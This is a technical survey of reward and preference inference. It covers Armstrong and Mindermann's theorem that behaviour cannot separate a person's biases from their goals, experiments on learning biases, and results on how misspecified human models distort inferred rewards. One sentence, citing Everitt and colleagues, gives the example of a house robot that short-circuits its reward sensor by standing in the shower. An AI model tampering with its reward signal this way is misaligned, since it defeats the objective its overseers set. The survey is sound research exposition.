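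If the analyst doesn't know the person's biases, the same behaviour can support opposite conclusions about what the person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. With enough data, it seems natural to learn the student's biases and objective together instead of assuming either.

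The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered an idealised version of this task in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The analyst has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open. The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but a system that copies it will do exactly as well as the person. Doing better requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano called the model of the person's errors "the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

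### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call the behavioural model a *planner*, written $p$. It takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and limitations. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if

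$$p(R)=\pi.$$

As in Christiano's version, the analyst knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and wants to split it into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for every $\pi$ and every $R$, there is a $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$ for every $R$.

Watching the person in more environments, which helped so much when the planner was known, doesn't help here. The policy already includes what the person does in every situation, and the theorem covers the whole of it. Bayesian inference runs into the same problem. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function, the analyst needs

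$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and the behaviour does not supply $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and think the can contains tuna. The table lists the second explanation and three stranger ones, using made-up rewards.

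| Planner | Reward for anchovies | Reward for tuna | Why Ben takes the anchovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible | 0 | 1 | He wants tuna and misreads the can |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | He would take them whatever he wanted |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs *degenerate*, and such pairs exist for any policy. The indifferent planner always returns $\pi$, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. For the greedy planner, let $R_\pi$ be 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always the one the person took. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it produces the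 same behaviour from $-R_\pi$. Ben's actions are therefore all correct under the greedy pair and all mistakes under the anti-greedy pair.

The reversal also works for explanations that seem sensible. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R)=\pi.$$

So every explanation has a counterpart with the opposite reward function. In the first row's counterpart, Ben dislikes tuna, tries to get what he dislikes, and misreads the can. An assistant acting on the first row's explanation would hand him the tuna, while one acting on the counterpart would hide it.

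### How much the ambiguity can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show how badly an AI system could do when it acts for a person whose reward function it can't determine. That paper is about systems that receive false reward signals, such as a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret (its shortfall from the best possible total reward) is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

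The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reverse of $R$ is $1-R$, so over 100 steps a policy that earns $x$ under $R$ earns $100-x$ under the reverse. Suppose that under $R$ the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. Under the reverse, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 90. The system's regret, which is how far its policy falls short of the best one, is therefore $90-x$ if $R$ is correct and $90-(100-x)=x-10$ if the reverse is. These add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more. A system that hedges by choosing a policy with $x=50$ has a regret of 40 in both cases, while one that chooses the best policy for $R$ has no regret if $R$ is correct and a regret of 80 if the reverse is.

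This argument holds only if every reward function and every form of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because under that assumption the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a version for only two possible worlds. If both worlds would produce the same record of a person's past but require different actions, any procedure's chances of picking the right action in each world add up to at most 1, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or good reasons to exclude one of the worlds would remove the problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result about passively observing users with unknown biases.

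### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many theories fit any set of scientific data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more original claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they seem absurd. They measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability.

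Their argument has four steps.

1. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. Given a program for $p$ and $R$, the short instruction "apply $p$ to $R$" outputs $\pi$.
2. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. Given a program for $\pi$, the indifferent planner only has to run it and ignore the reward. The reward $R_\pi$ only has to check whether an action is the one $\pi$ would choose, and the greedy planner is a short search for the highest number. All three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
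3. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the twin of the correct explanation is about as simple as the correct explanation.
4. The reasonable pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify the person's errors.

The fourth step depends on how much detail human biases contain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get such differences right and imply, for every situation, how far the person's choice falls short of their best one. The degenerate pairs contain almost none of this information, because the shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

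Suppose the policy takes a million bits to write down, a degenerate pair takes 100 bits more, and the reasonable pair takes 1,000 bits more. The degenerate pair is then $2^{900}$ times more probable than the reasonable pair under the prior. More data can't change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, with the split chosen to make the planner and the reward function equally complex.

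### Where the argument is weakest

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is "clearly false" in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. They exclude such cases by considering only languages in which basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, add few bits. They rely on intuition for how few, and describe what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem. In most of science, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because rival theories eventually make different predictions. The competing pairs here always make the same predictions, so the choice of language can permanently decide the outcome.

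The other weak point is the fourth step. By a "reasonable" pair, Armstrong and Mindermann mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define this formally, since a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. They call their arguments for this step "mostly qualitative" and present the conclusion as a conjecture. Part of their evidence is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

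But a reasonable pair, however complex, could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the brain contained a stored objective and a fallible planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might have to describe both. The degenerate pairs, which include a program for that behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a program can reproduce a person's choices without specifying which of them are errors, so labelling the errors takes extra information. In a published NIPS review (2018), one referee objected that an earlier draft assumed this without justification, but found their later explanation convincing.

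The sign flip is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the fourth step. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its sign-flipped version might be only 10 bits longer. The prior would then favour the reasonable pair by about 1,000 to 1, but a language with slightly different built-in operations could reverse those odds.

The theorem is only about behaviour, but looking inside the person's head would not settle the matter either without assumptions about what its internal parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a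 computer program, one could tell from her code whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if variables with names like "cards" meant what they appeared to mean. In a later talk, Armstrong made the same point about a diagram of an agent with the labels erased. The boxes for knowledge and preferences had the same connections, so he could swap them. He accepted that each extra assumption about the agent's structure rules out many possibilities, though the ones he had made so far were not nearly enough.

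### Assumptions that could break the tie

People often agree about each other's mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions* concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let data determine the rest.

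Later papers sometimes cite the theorem for a broader conclusion. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, write that inferring preferences "from our behavior alone" is impossible. That is accurate only if "alone" also excludes assumptions about how people choose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even treating human values as a utility function is a normative commitment, and a false one. The theorem doesn't show that this assumption is false, because it establishes only that an analyst needs some assumption.

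Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough to let a program learn a person's biases from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but not the sign flip, because someone who always tries to minimise $-R$ is consistent. They therefore also assumed either that the analyst knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

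In games, the analyst may plausibly know the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis server, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If the analyst is sure of this reward, good serving is evidence against the idea that the server is trying to do badly. The analyst can then learn how the server plans and apply that knowledge to tasks where the reward is unknown. This transfer may fail because, as Shah and colleagues say, people probably have different biases in different tasks.

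### An attempt to learn biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested both assumptions on simulated people in 14-by-14 grid mazes, each with rewards or penalties in seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, planned detours to avoid them, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all. A neural network learned to imitate the person's planning, and the program then searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour.

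In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 examples and the program inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other version, the rewards were unknown in all 8,000 examples, but the network first trained on 7,000 simulated examples of perfect planning. Each method's score is the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by planning for the inferred rewards. The table gives average scores over the twelve types, all obtained with the same kind of network.

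| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn biases, with known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn biases, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn biases, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model, but only with one of the two extra assumptions. With neither, the inferred rewards were almost useless, yet this version best predicted what the noise-free people would do in new mazes with the same rewards and different walls. For perfect planners, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. Choosing the model that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing the one with the least accurate inferred rewards, which is the problem Christiano described.

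The gain from learning biases was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a neural network to do it. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning, the score for perfect planners rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods for every noise-free biased type, even though none of them planned perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfection does little harm if the person eventually reaches the best square, since that reveals where it is. Noise was much more damaging, and the exact calculation scored only 9% for people who were noisy but otherwise unbiased. So the biases in this test may have been unusually harmless, and no real people took part. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice, assumed or learned, will ever be completely accurate.

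### People who learn, and people who say they were wrong

Near-optimal planning is a strong assumption for someone who is still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) instead assumes that the person improves, so that their average regret shrinks towards zero. A simple method then recovers good actions by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person did last and 0 to everything else. If the person's total regret after 10,000 choices is at most 100, someone who follows the method's predictions has a total regret of at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

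This is nearly the reward function from the greedy degenerate pair. It does no harm here because, under the assumption, the person's own behaviour becomes nearly optimal. But it doesn't show how much better one action is than another, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover these differences from such a learner. If the person becomes Boltzmann-rational with a known level of noise, the analyst can recover the differences too. Neither assumption covers a bias that experience never corrects.

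Another source of normative assumptions is what people say about their own mistakes. If Ben says that he hates anchovies, the can in his basket looks like an error. De Font-Reaulx adds that a person's values are connected. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, so an analyst who knows one of these values can often infer the other. Similarly, the analyst can guess that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if the stranger has never encountered one. However, these connections can't determine which values are positive and which are negative. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome's total value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other valued outcomes, so reversing the sign of every intrinsic value also reverses every total value and leaves the connections intact. The analyst still has to assume that Miriam generally acts to get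 what she values and that Ben generally means what he says.

What people say about their mistakes also depends on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order changed the values people reported, and in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An analyst who relies on these judgements has to decide which to trust. Armstrong hopes that psychologists have already done much of this work, and that a modest set of starting assumptions would let a program use their research on what counts as a bias.

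Even a complete account of someone's beliefs and desires may leave open which desires an assistant should serve. De Font-Reaulx considers a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is nearly harmless. An assistant could help them get what they want now, or what they would want if they knew the risks.

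## How wrong may the model of the person be?

Every behavioural model simplifies how people choose, so the analyst's model will always be somewhat wrong. The harm depends on the kind of error as well as its size. An analyst who overestimates how noisy a person is can still learn exactly how that person ranks every policy, but an analyst who is off by 0.01 about the person's discount factor may infer a reward function that ranks policies very differently from the true one.

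### When an error is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into a definition. Let $R^*$ be the person's true reward function, $g$ the way they really turn rewards into a policy, and $f$ the way the analyst thinks they do. The analyst sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on a reward function $R_H$ that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

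$$f(R_H)=g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if four conditions hold.

1. Whenever $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$, the rewards $R_H$ and $R^*$ are equivalent for the purpose at hand. They might need to have the same best policies, for example, or to rank all policies the same way.
2. The person never behaves in a way that is impossible under the model.
3. The model would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct.
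4. The model is in fact wrong, so $f$ and $g$ differ.

The first condition is the main requirement. The second is needed because algorithms differ in how they respond to data that is impossible under the model. The third excludes cases where a poor model gives good answers only because the person's quirks happen to compensate for what the model misses.

For any model that meets the third condition, an error is harmless exactly when the person, whatever their objective, acts as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent objective. For instance, a wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change how policies rank.

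### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate apply this test to three models: perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, and the model Cao and colleagues use, in which people allow for the randomness in their own later choices.

| Assumed model | Harmless errors if only the best policy matters | Harmless errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong temperature |
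| Cao and colleagues' model | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |
| Perfect choice | None | None |

The Boltzmann model can be very wrong about a person and still identify the best policy. Suppose that options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a person who picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. No temperature can produce these choices, because the person picks the worst option more often than the middle one. An analyst who uses the model will wrongly rank C above B but still put A first, and so will choose the best option as long as A is available.

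Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. The analyst may assume the wrong temperature, and the true temperature may even differ between people who want different things, but each person's temperature must be the same in every state. Suppose that a person gets easy and hard questions at random and equally often, and that a wrong answer to either kind lowers the reward by 2. The person's temperature is 1 on easy questions and 2 on hard ones, so they answer 88% of the easy questions correctly and 73% of the hard ones. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 for both will infer that a wrong answer to a hard question lowers the reward by only 1. The analyst will therefore prefer a policy that gets every hard question wrong to one that gets every easy question wrong, although the two are equally bad.

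Confusing the two noisy models can also lead an analyst to infer the wrong objective. Suppose a journey with two changes is slightly quicker than a direct train, provided the traveller catches every connection. Someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may usually take the direct train. A Boltzmann analyst, who assumes that people plan as if they will make no further mistakes, would conclude that the direct train is better even for a traveller who never misses a connection.

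The perfect-choice model tolerates no errors because every possible pattern of best actions fits some reward. If a person departs from the model, they behave as a perfect chooser with different best policies would, so the analyst cannot recognise the behaviour as a mistake. The Boltzmann model tolerates some errors because the scale of the reward affects behaviour but not the ranking of policies, so an error that changes only the inferred scale leaves the ranking correct.

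### Wrong about patience or beliefs

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. None is robust to wrong transition probabilities either, whether the analyst misunderstands the environment or understands it but doesn't realise that the person has false beliefs about it. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake about either the discount factor or the transition probabilities can even prevent the analyst from finding the best policy, whatever values they use afterwards.

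These results follow from the ambiguity that made transfer to new settings unreliable, as the two-room example shows. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.5 but the analyst assumes 0.51. As before, the person's taste for room 1 is $c$ and their penalty for picking it is $c/2$, so they pick each room half the time. Under the analyst's assumption, a 50/50 split requires a penalty of 0.51 times the taste, so the analyst infers a taste of some unknown size $c'$ and a penalty of $0.51c'$.

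If the analyst now plans with a discount factor of 0.5, the two rooms are equally good under the true reward, but one is better under the inferred reward unless $c'$ is zero. With a discount factor of 0.51, one room is better under the true reward, but the two are equal under the inferred reward. With 0.9, the advantage of picking room 1 is $0.4c$ under the true reward and $0.39c'$ under the inferred reward, and the two may have opposite signs.

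A person may not have a constant discount factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ days away might be worth $1/(1+t)$ of its immediate value. Someone who discounts this way prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5 now. But they prefer 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days, because these are worth about 0.47 and 0.32. With a constant discount factor, the choice would be the same in both cases. An analyst who assumes a daily factor of 0.9, and sees the person choose the immediate reward over 15 tomorrow, will conclude that the immediate reward is worth at least 13.5, when it is worth 10.

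One response is to include the bias in the model. Skalse and Abate cite *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman analysed inference from people who discount approximately hyperbolically. This helps to the extent that the new model is accurate, but the analyst can still get its parameters wrong.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

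So far, we have only asked whether an inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. A slightly wrong discount factor might be acceptable if it caused only a slightly wrong reward, but checking this requires a measure of distance between rewards.

The size of the difference between two reward functions doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 can change its values hugely without changing the ranking. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs hardly changes the values but reverses the ranking.

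Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". To compute one, they first remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies compare, which are potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. They then rescale what is left of each reward to length 1 and measure the distance between the results. Their standard version uses half the straight-line distance, which ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways.

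If a person repeatedly chooses among three actions and nothing else changes, shaping can only add the same constant to each action's reward, so the first step is to subtract the average reward.

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 5, 0) | (10, 0, 5) |
| Average removed | (5, 0, −5) | (5, −5, 0) |
| Rescaled to length 1 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |

The rescaled rewards are 1 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.5. Both rewards have the same best action, but optimising the wrong one can still greatly reduce the true reward. Suppose a system chooses the first two actions equally often, then switches to always taking the third. Its average stays at 5 under the second reward but falls from 7.5 to 0 under the first, a loss of three quarters of the whole range.

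STARC distances limit this kind of loss from both sides. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a fixed constant. There is also always some such switch that costs at least the same expression with a smaller positive constant in place of $U$. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible.

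The reason is geometric. Changing a policy changes how often each transition happens, and the total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. After the first two steps, each reward is a direction in which policies improve. If two rewards have similar directions, a change that is good under one can do only a little harm under the other, and the possible harm grows with the angle between them. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

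### Small errors, large mistakes

By this measure, a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't guarantee a small mistake. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, no bound below 0.5 on the distance can be guaranteed, however small the error.

They also consider small discrepancies, from any source, between the model's predictions and what the person really does. These matter even for an analyst with the right model, because a policy estimated from a finite sample is never exactly right. They find that a model is safe against small discrepancies if and only if it assigns clearly different behaviour to clearly different rewards. No continuous model does this, and both noisy models are continuous.

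Their proof uses people who are nearly indifferent. At a temperature of 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste picks it 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred reward. This counts as a large error under STARC, which measures losses as a share of what is at stake, but the absolute loss is tiny because almost nothing is at stake. Skalse and Abate show that requiring the reward function to have a fixed size doesn't avoid the problem, since shaping can make a reward function larger without raising the stakes.

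Strong preferences cause a similar problem with more at stake. At a temperature of 1, a person with the rewards (10, 5, 0) takes the three actions about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% of the time. With (10, 0, 5), the last two figures swap. Each action's frequency differs by less than one percentage point between the two rewards, but the wrong choice can lose three quarters of the range.

### Tests with simulated and real people

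Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too begin with a worst case. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct such a person by adding a strong attraction to the observed actions and almost nothing else. They consider this unlikely in practice.

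They then prove that the mistake shrinks in step with the error in the model if two assumptions hold. One is that the data identify the reward's parameters $\theta$ uniquely. The other, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that raising the reward for something never makes a person who has begun to choose it switch back. Someone who comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla should not return to vanilla as chocolate gets better. Under these assumptions,

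$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{\text{inferred}}-\theta_{\text{true}}\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average divergence between person and model}),$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices depends on $\theta$. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a person who picks an option 73% of the time and a model that predicts 50%, it is about 0.11.

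The theorem covers errors in the discount factor, but the guarantee can be very weak. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error, with a multiplier that grows quickly as people become more patient. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the divergence is only guaranteed to be at most 500. The resulting mistake must eventually shrink as this error does, but the formula alone doesn't show that an error of 0.01 is small enough.

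Their experiments give a better idea of what happens in ordinary cases. In three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. There was lava along the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going wrong. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others were too short-sighted. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal. In the game Lunar Lander, the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, when the analyst's model differed only slightly from the simulated person, the inferred value or position was only slightly wrong.

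Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true person. The analyst's model was a mixture of a near-perfect pilot and this imitation, and the mistake shrank as the imitation's share grew. This is encouraging, but the analyst's model improved by including more of the program it was meant to match. Correcting one of a person's biases while leaving another in place may not shrink the mistake as steadily.

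Learning from a person's choices with the wrong model of that person can be worse than learning nothing. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect choice, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and three kinds of short-sightedness, in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. When they treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the probabilities they inferred for the rewards were sometimes worse than the ones they started with. In one of their grid worlds, a person who looks only four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because the large one is too far away for them to consider. An analyst who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

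If the analyst had the right model, however, seven of the eight departures (all but loss aversion) could make the reward easier to infer than perfect choice did. The same pattern appeared in a driving task with four possible rewards, where the simulated drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The second column below shows the geometric average of the probability that the analyst gave to the true reward, calculated from the researchers' log loss. This probability started at 25%. The last two columns come from a different inference method.

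| Steps planned ahead | Probability given to true reward | Similarity of inferred and true reward (maximum 1) | Normalised return from optimising the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged between two cars regardless of their preferences, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those preferences. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The last row also shows that a badly wrong reward can still produce fairly good driving in the same situation.

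An analyst can benefit from an imperfect model of the person. *Human irrationality* reports that assuming the right bias with the wrong strength was, in many cases, better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even modeling a person with a fixed planning horizon as one with a low discount factor, or the reverse, was better than ignoring the bias. The theorems don't cover either kind of error.

### Options the person never noticed

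An analyst can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shelf also holds a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

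The purchase gives no evidence of which pack the shopper prefers, and repeating it makes the robot's mistake worse. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the shopper's reward for the expensive pack is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than for the cheap one. Each purchase multiplies the robot's odds in favour of "higher" by about 2.7, so after ten purchases they are about 22,000 to 1.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person showed the robot the best route among those the person had considered, and the robot made a random mistake about which routes those were. The researchers divided the mistakes into five classes of 24 cases each and compared the robot with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero in every class, because the mistakes usually didn't shift the robot's beliefs enough to change what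 it did. The researchers also proved that such mistakes cancel out on average if the person would pick the same route from either set of options and each set is as likely to be the real one as the imagined one.

Some cases were much worse than the averages suggested. The worst came from a class in which the person had overlooked the best route, and the robot assumed they had considered some routes they hadn't and left out others they had. In these cases the robot's loss could be ten times the largest loss in two neighbouring classes. At the extreme, the person's choice is the best of the routes they considered but the worst of those the robot assumes they considered, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

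This doesn't require a contrived bias. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every route had to end there. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person showed the robot a long route that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the safer route and rejected it. The resulting loss was 0.666 in a world where the goal had a weight of 2.

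### Do the worst cases predict ordinary ones?

The experiments mostly found smaller mistakes than the theorems allow, partly because they gave the analyst much less to learn. Hong and colleagues left one number unknown, Freedman and colleagues left two, and *Human irrationality* used short lists of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those that differ only by shaping, and their strongest negative results depend on doing so. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data identify a unique reward, which is rarely true, and for leaving open how often log-concavity holds.

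The negative results about discount factors and transition probabilities apply to every true reward, however ordinary, because some badly wrong reward always fits the behaviour. The analyst can avoid this only by considering a restricted set of rewards that includes the true one. For example, if rewards can't depend on where an action leads, redistribution among outcomes is no longer possible. If only a single transition can carry a reward, shaping is no longer possible either. Skalse and Abate add that one could study how often the inferred reward is close to the true one when the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards, but they leave most of that analysis to future work.

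The perfect-choice model tolerates no errors in theory, but in Shah and colleagues' mazes it failed badly with noisy people and worked well for several kinds of bias. This suggests the kind of error matters more than its size. Someone can be very noisy and still take the best action most often, and a Boltzmann analyst will then find the best policy. The peanut shopper is perfectly consistent, but always takes the worse option. The analyst can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of person they are watching, for the same reason that they can't separate a person's objective from their biases. But the analyst could ask the shopper whether they saw the cheaper pack, or move it to eye level and see what they buy next time.

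## Does the option chosen more often have the higher value?

If raters pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, A may still have the lower value, depending on the shape of the noise in their judgments. Suppose that how good each answer looks to a rater varies around its true value from one occasion to the next, and that the rater picks whichever looks better at the time. Let $v$ be how much better A looks than B on a given occasion. Because raters pick A 60% of the time, $v$ is usually positive, so its median is positive. But the true difference in value is the mean of $v$, which can be negative if A usually looks slightly better but occasionally looks much worse.

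Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, give an example with money. A person can have 1 for certain, or a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. An amount $m$ is worth $m^\alpha$ to them, where $\alpha$ reflects their taste for risk and is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4. They take the sure payment whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, which is 60% of the time. The sure payment is then worth at most 0.83 more than the lottery, but when $\alpha$ is above 1 the lottery can be worth as much as 2.31 more. On average the lottery is worth about 0.05 more, although the person usually turns it down. If the noise can have any shape, we can learn nothing from choice frequencies about which option has the higher average value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove this, and say that specialists already knew it.

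If we assume the noise is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so the option chosen more often has the higher average value. An analyst who knows the exact distribution of the noise doesn't need this assumption. For example, an analyst who knew how $\alpha$ varies could find that someone who takes the sure payment 60% of the time still values the lottery slightly more on average.

The difference between the noise in A's value and the noise in B's value is symmetric when the two are independent draws from the same distribution, even if that distribution is skewed. The lottery example doesn't meet this condition because the person's changing taste for risk affects the lottery's value to them but not the sure payment's.

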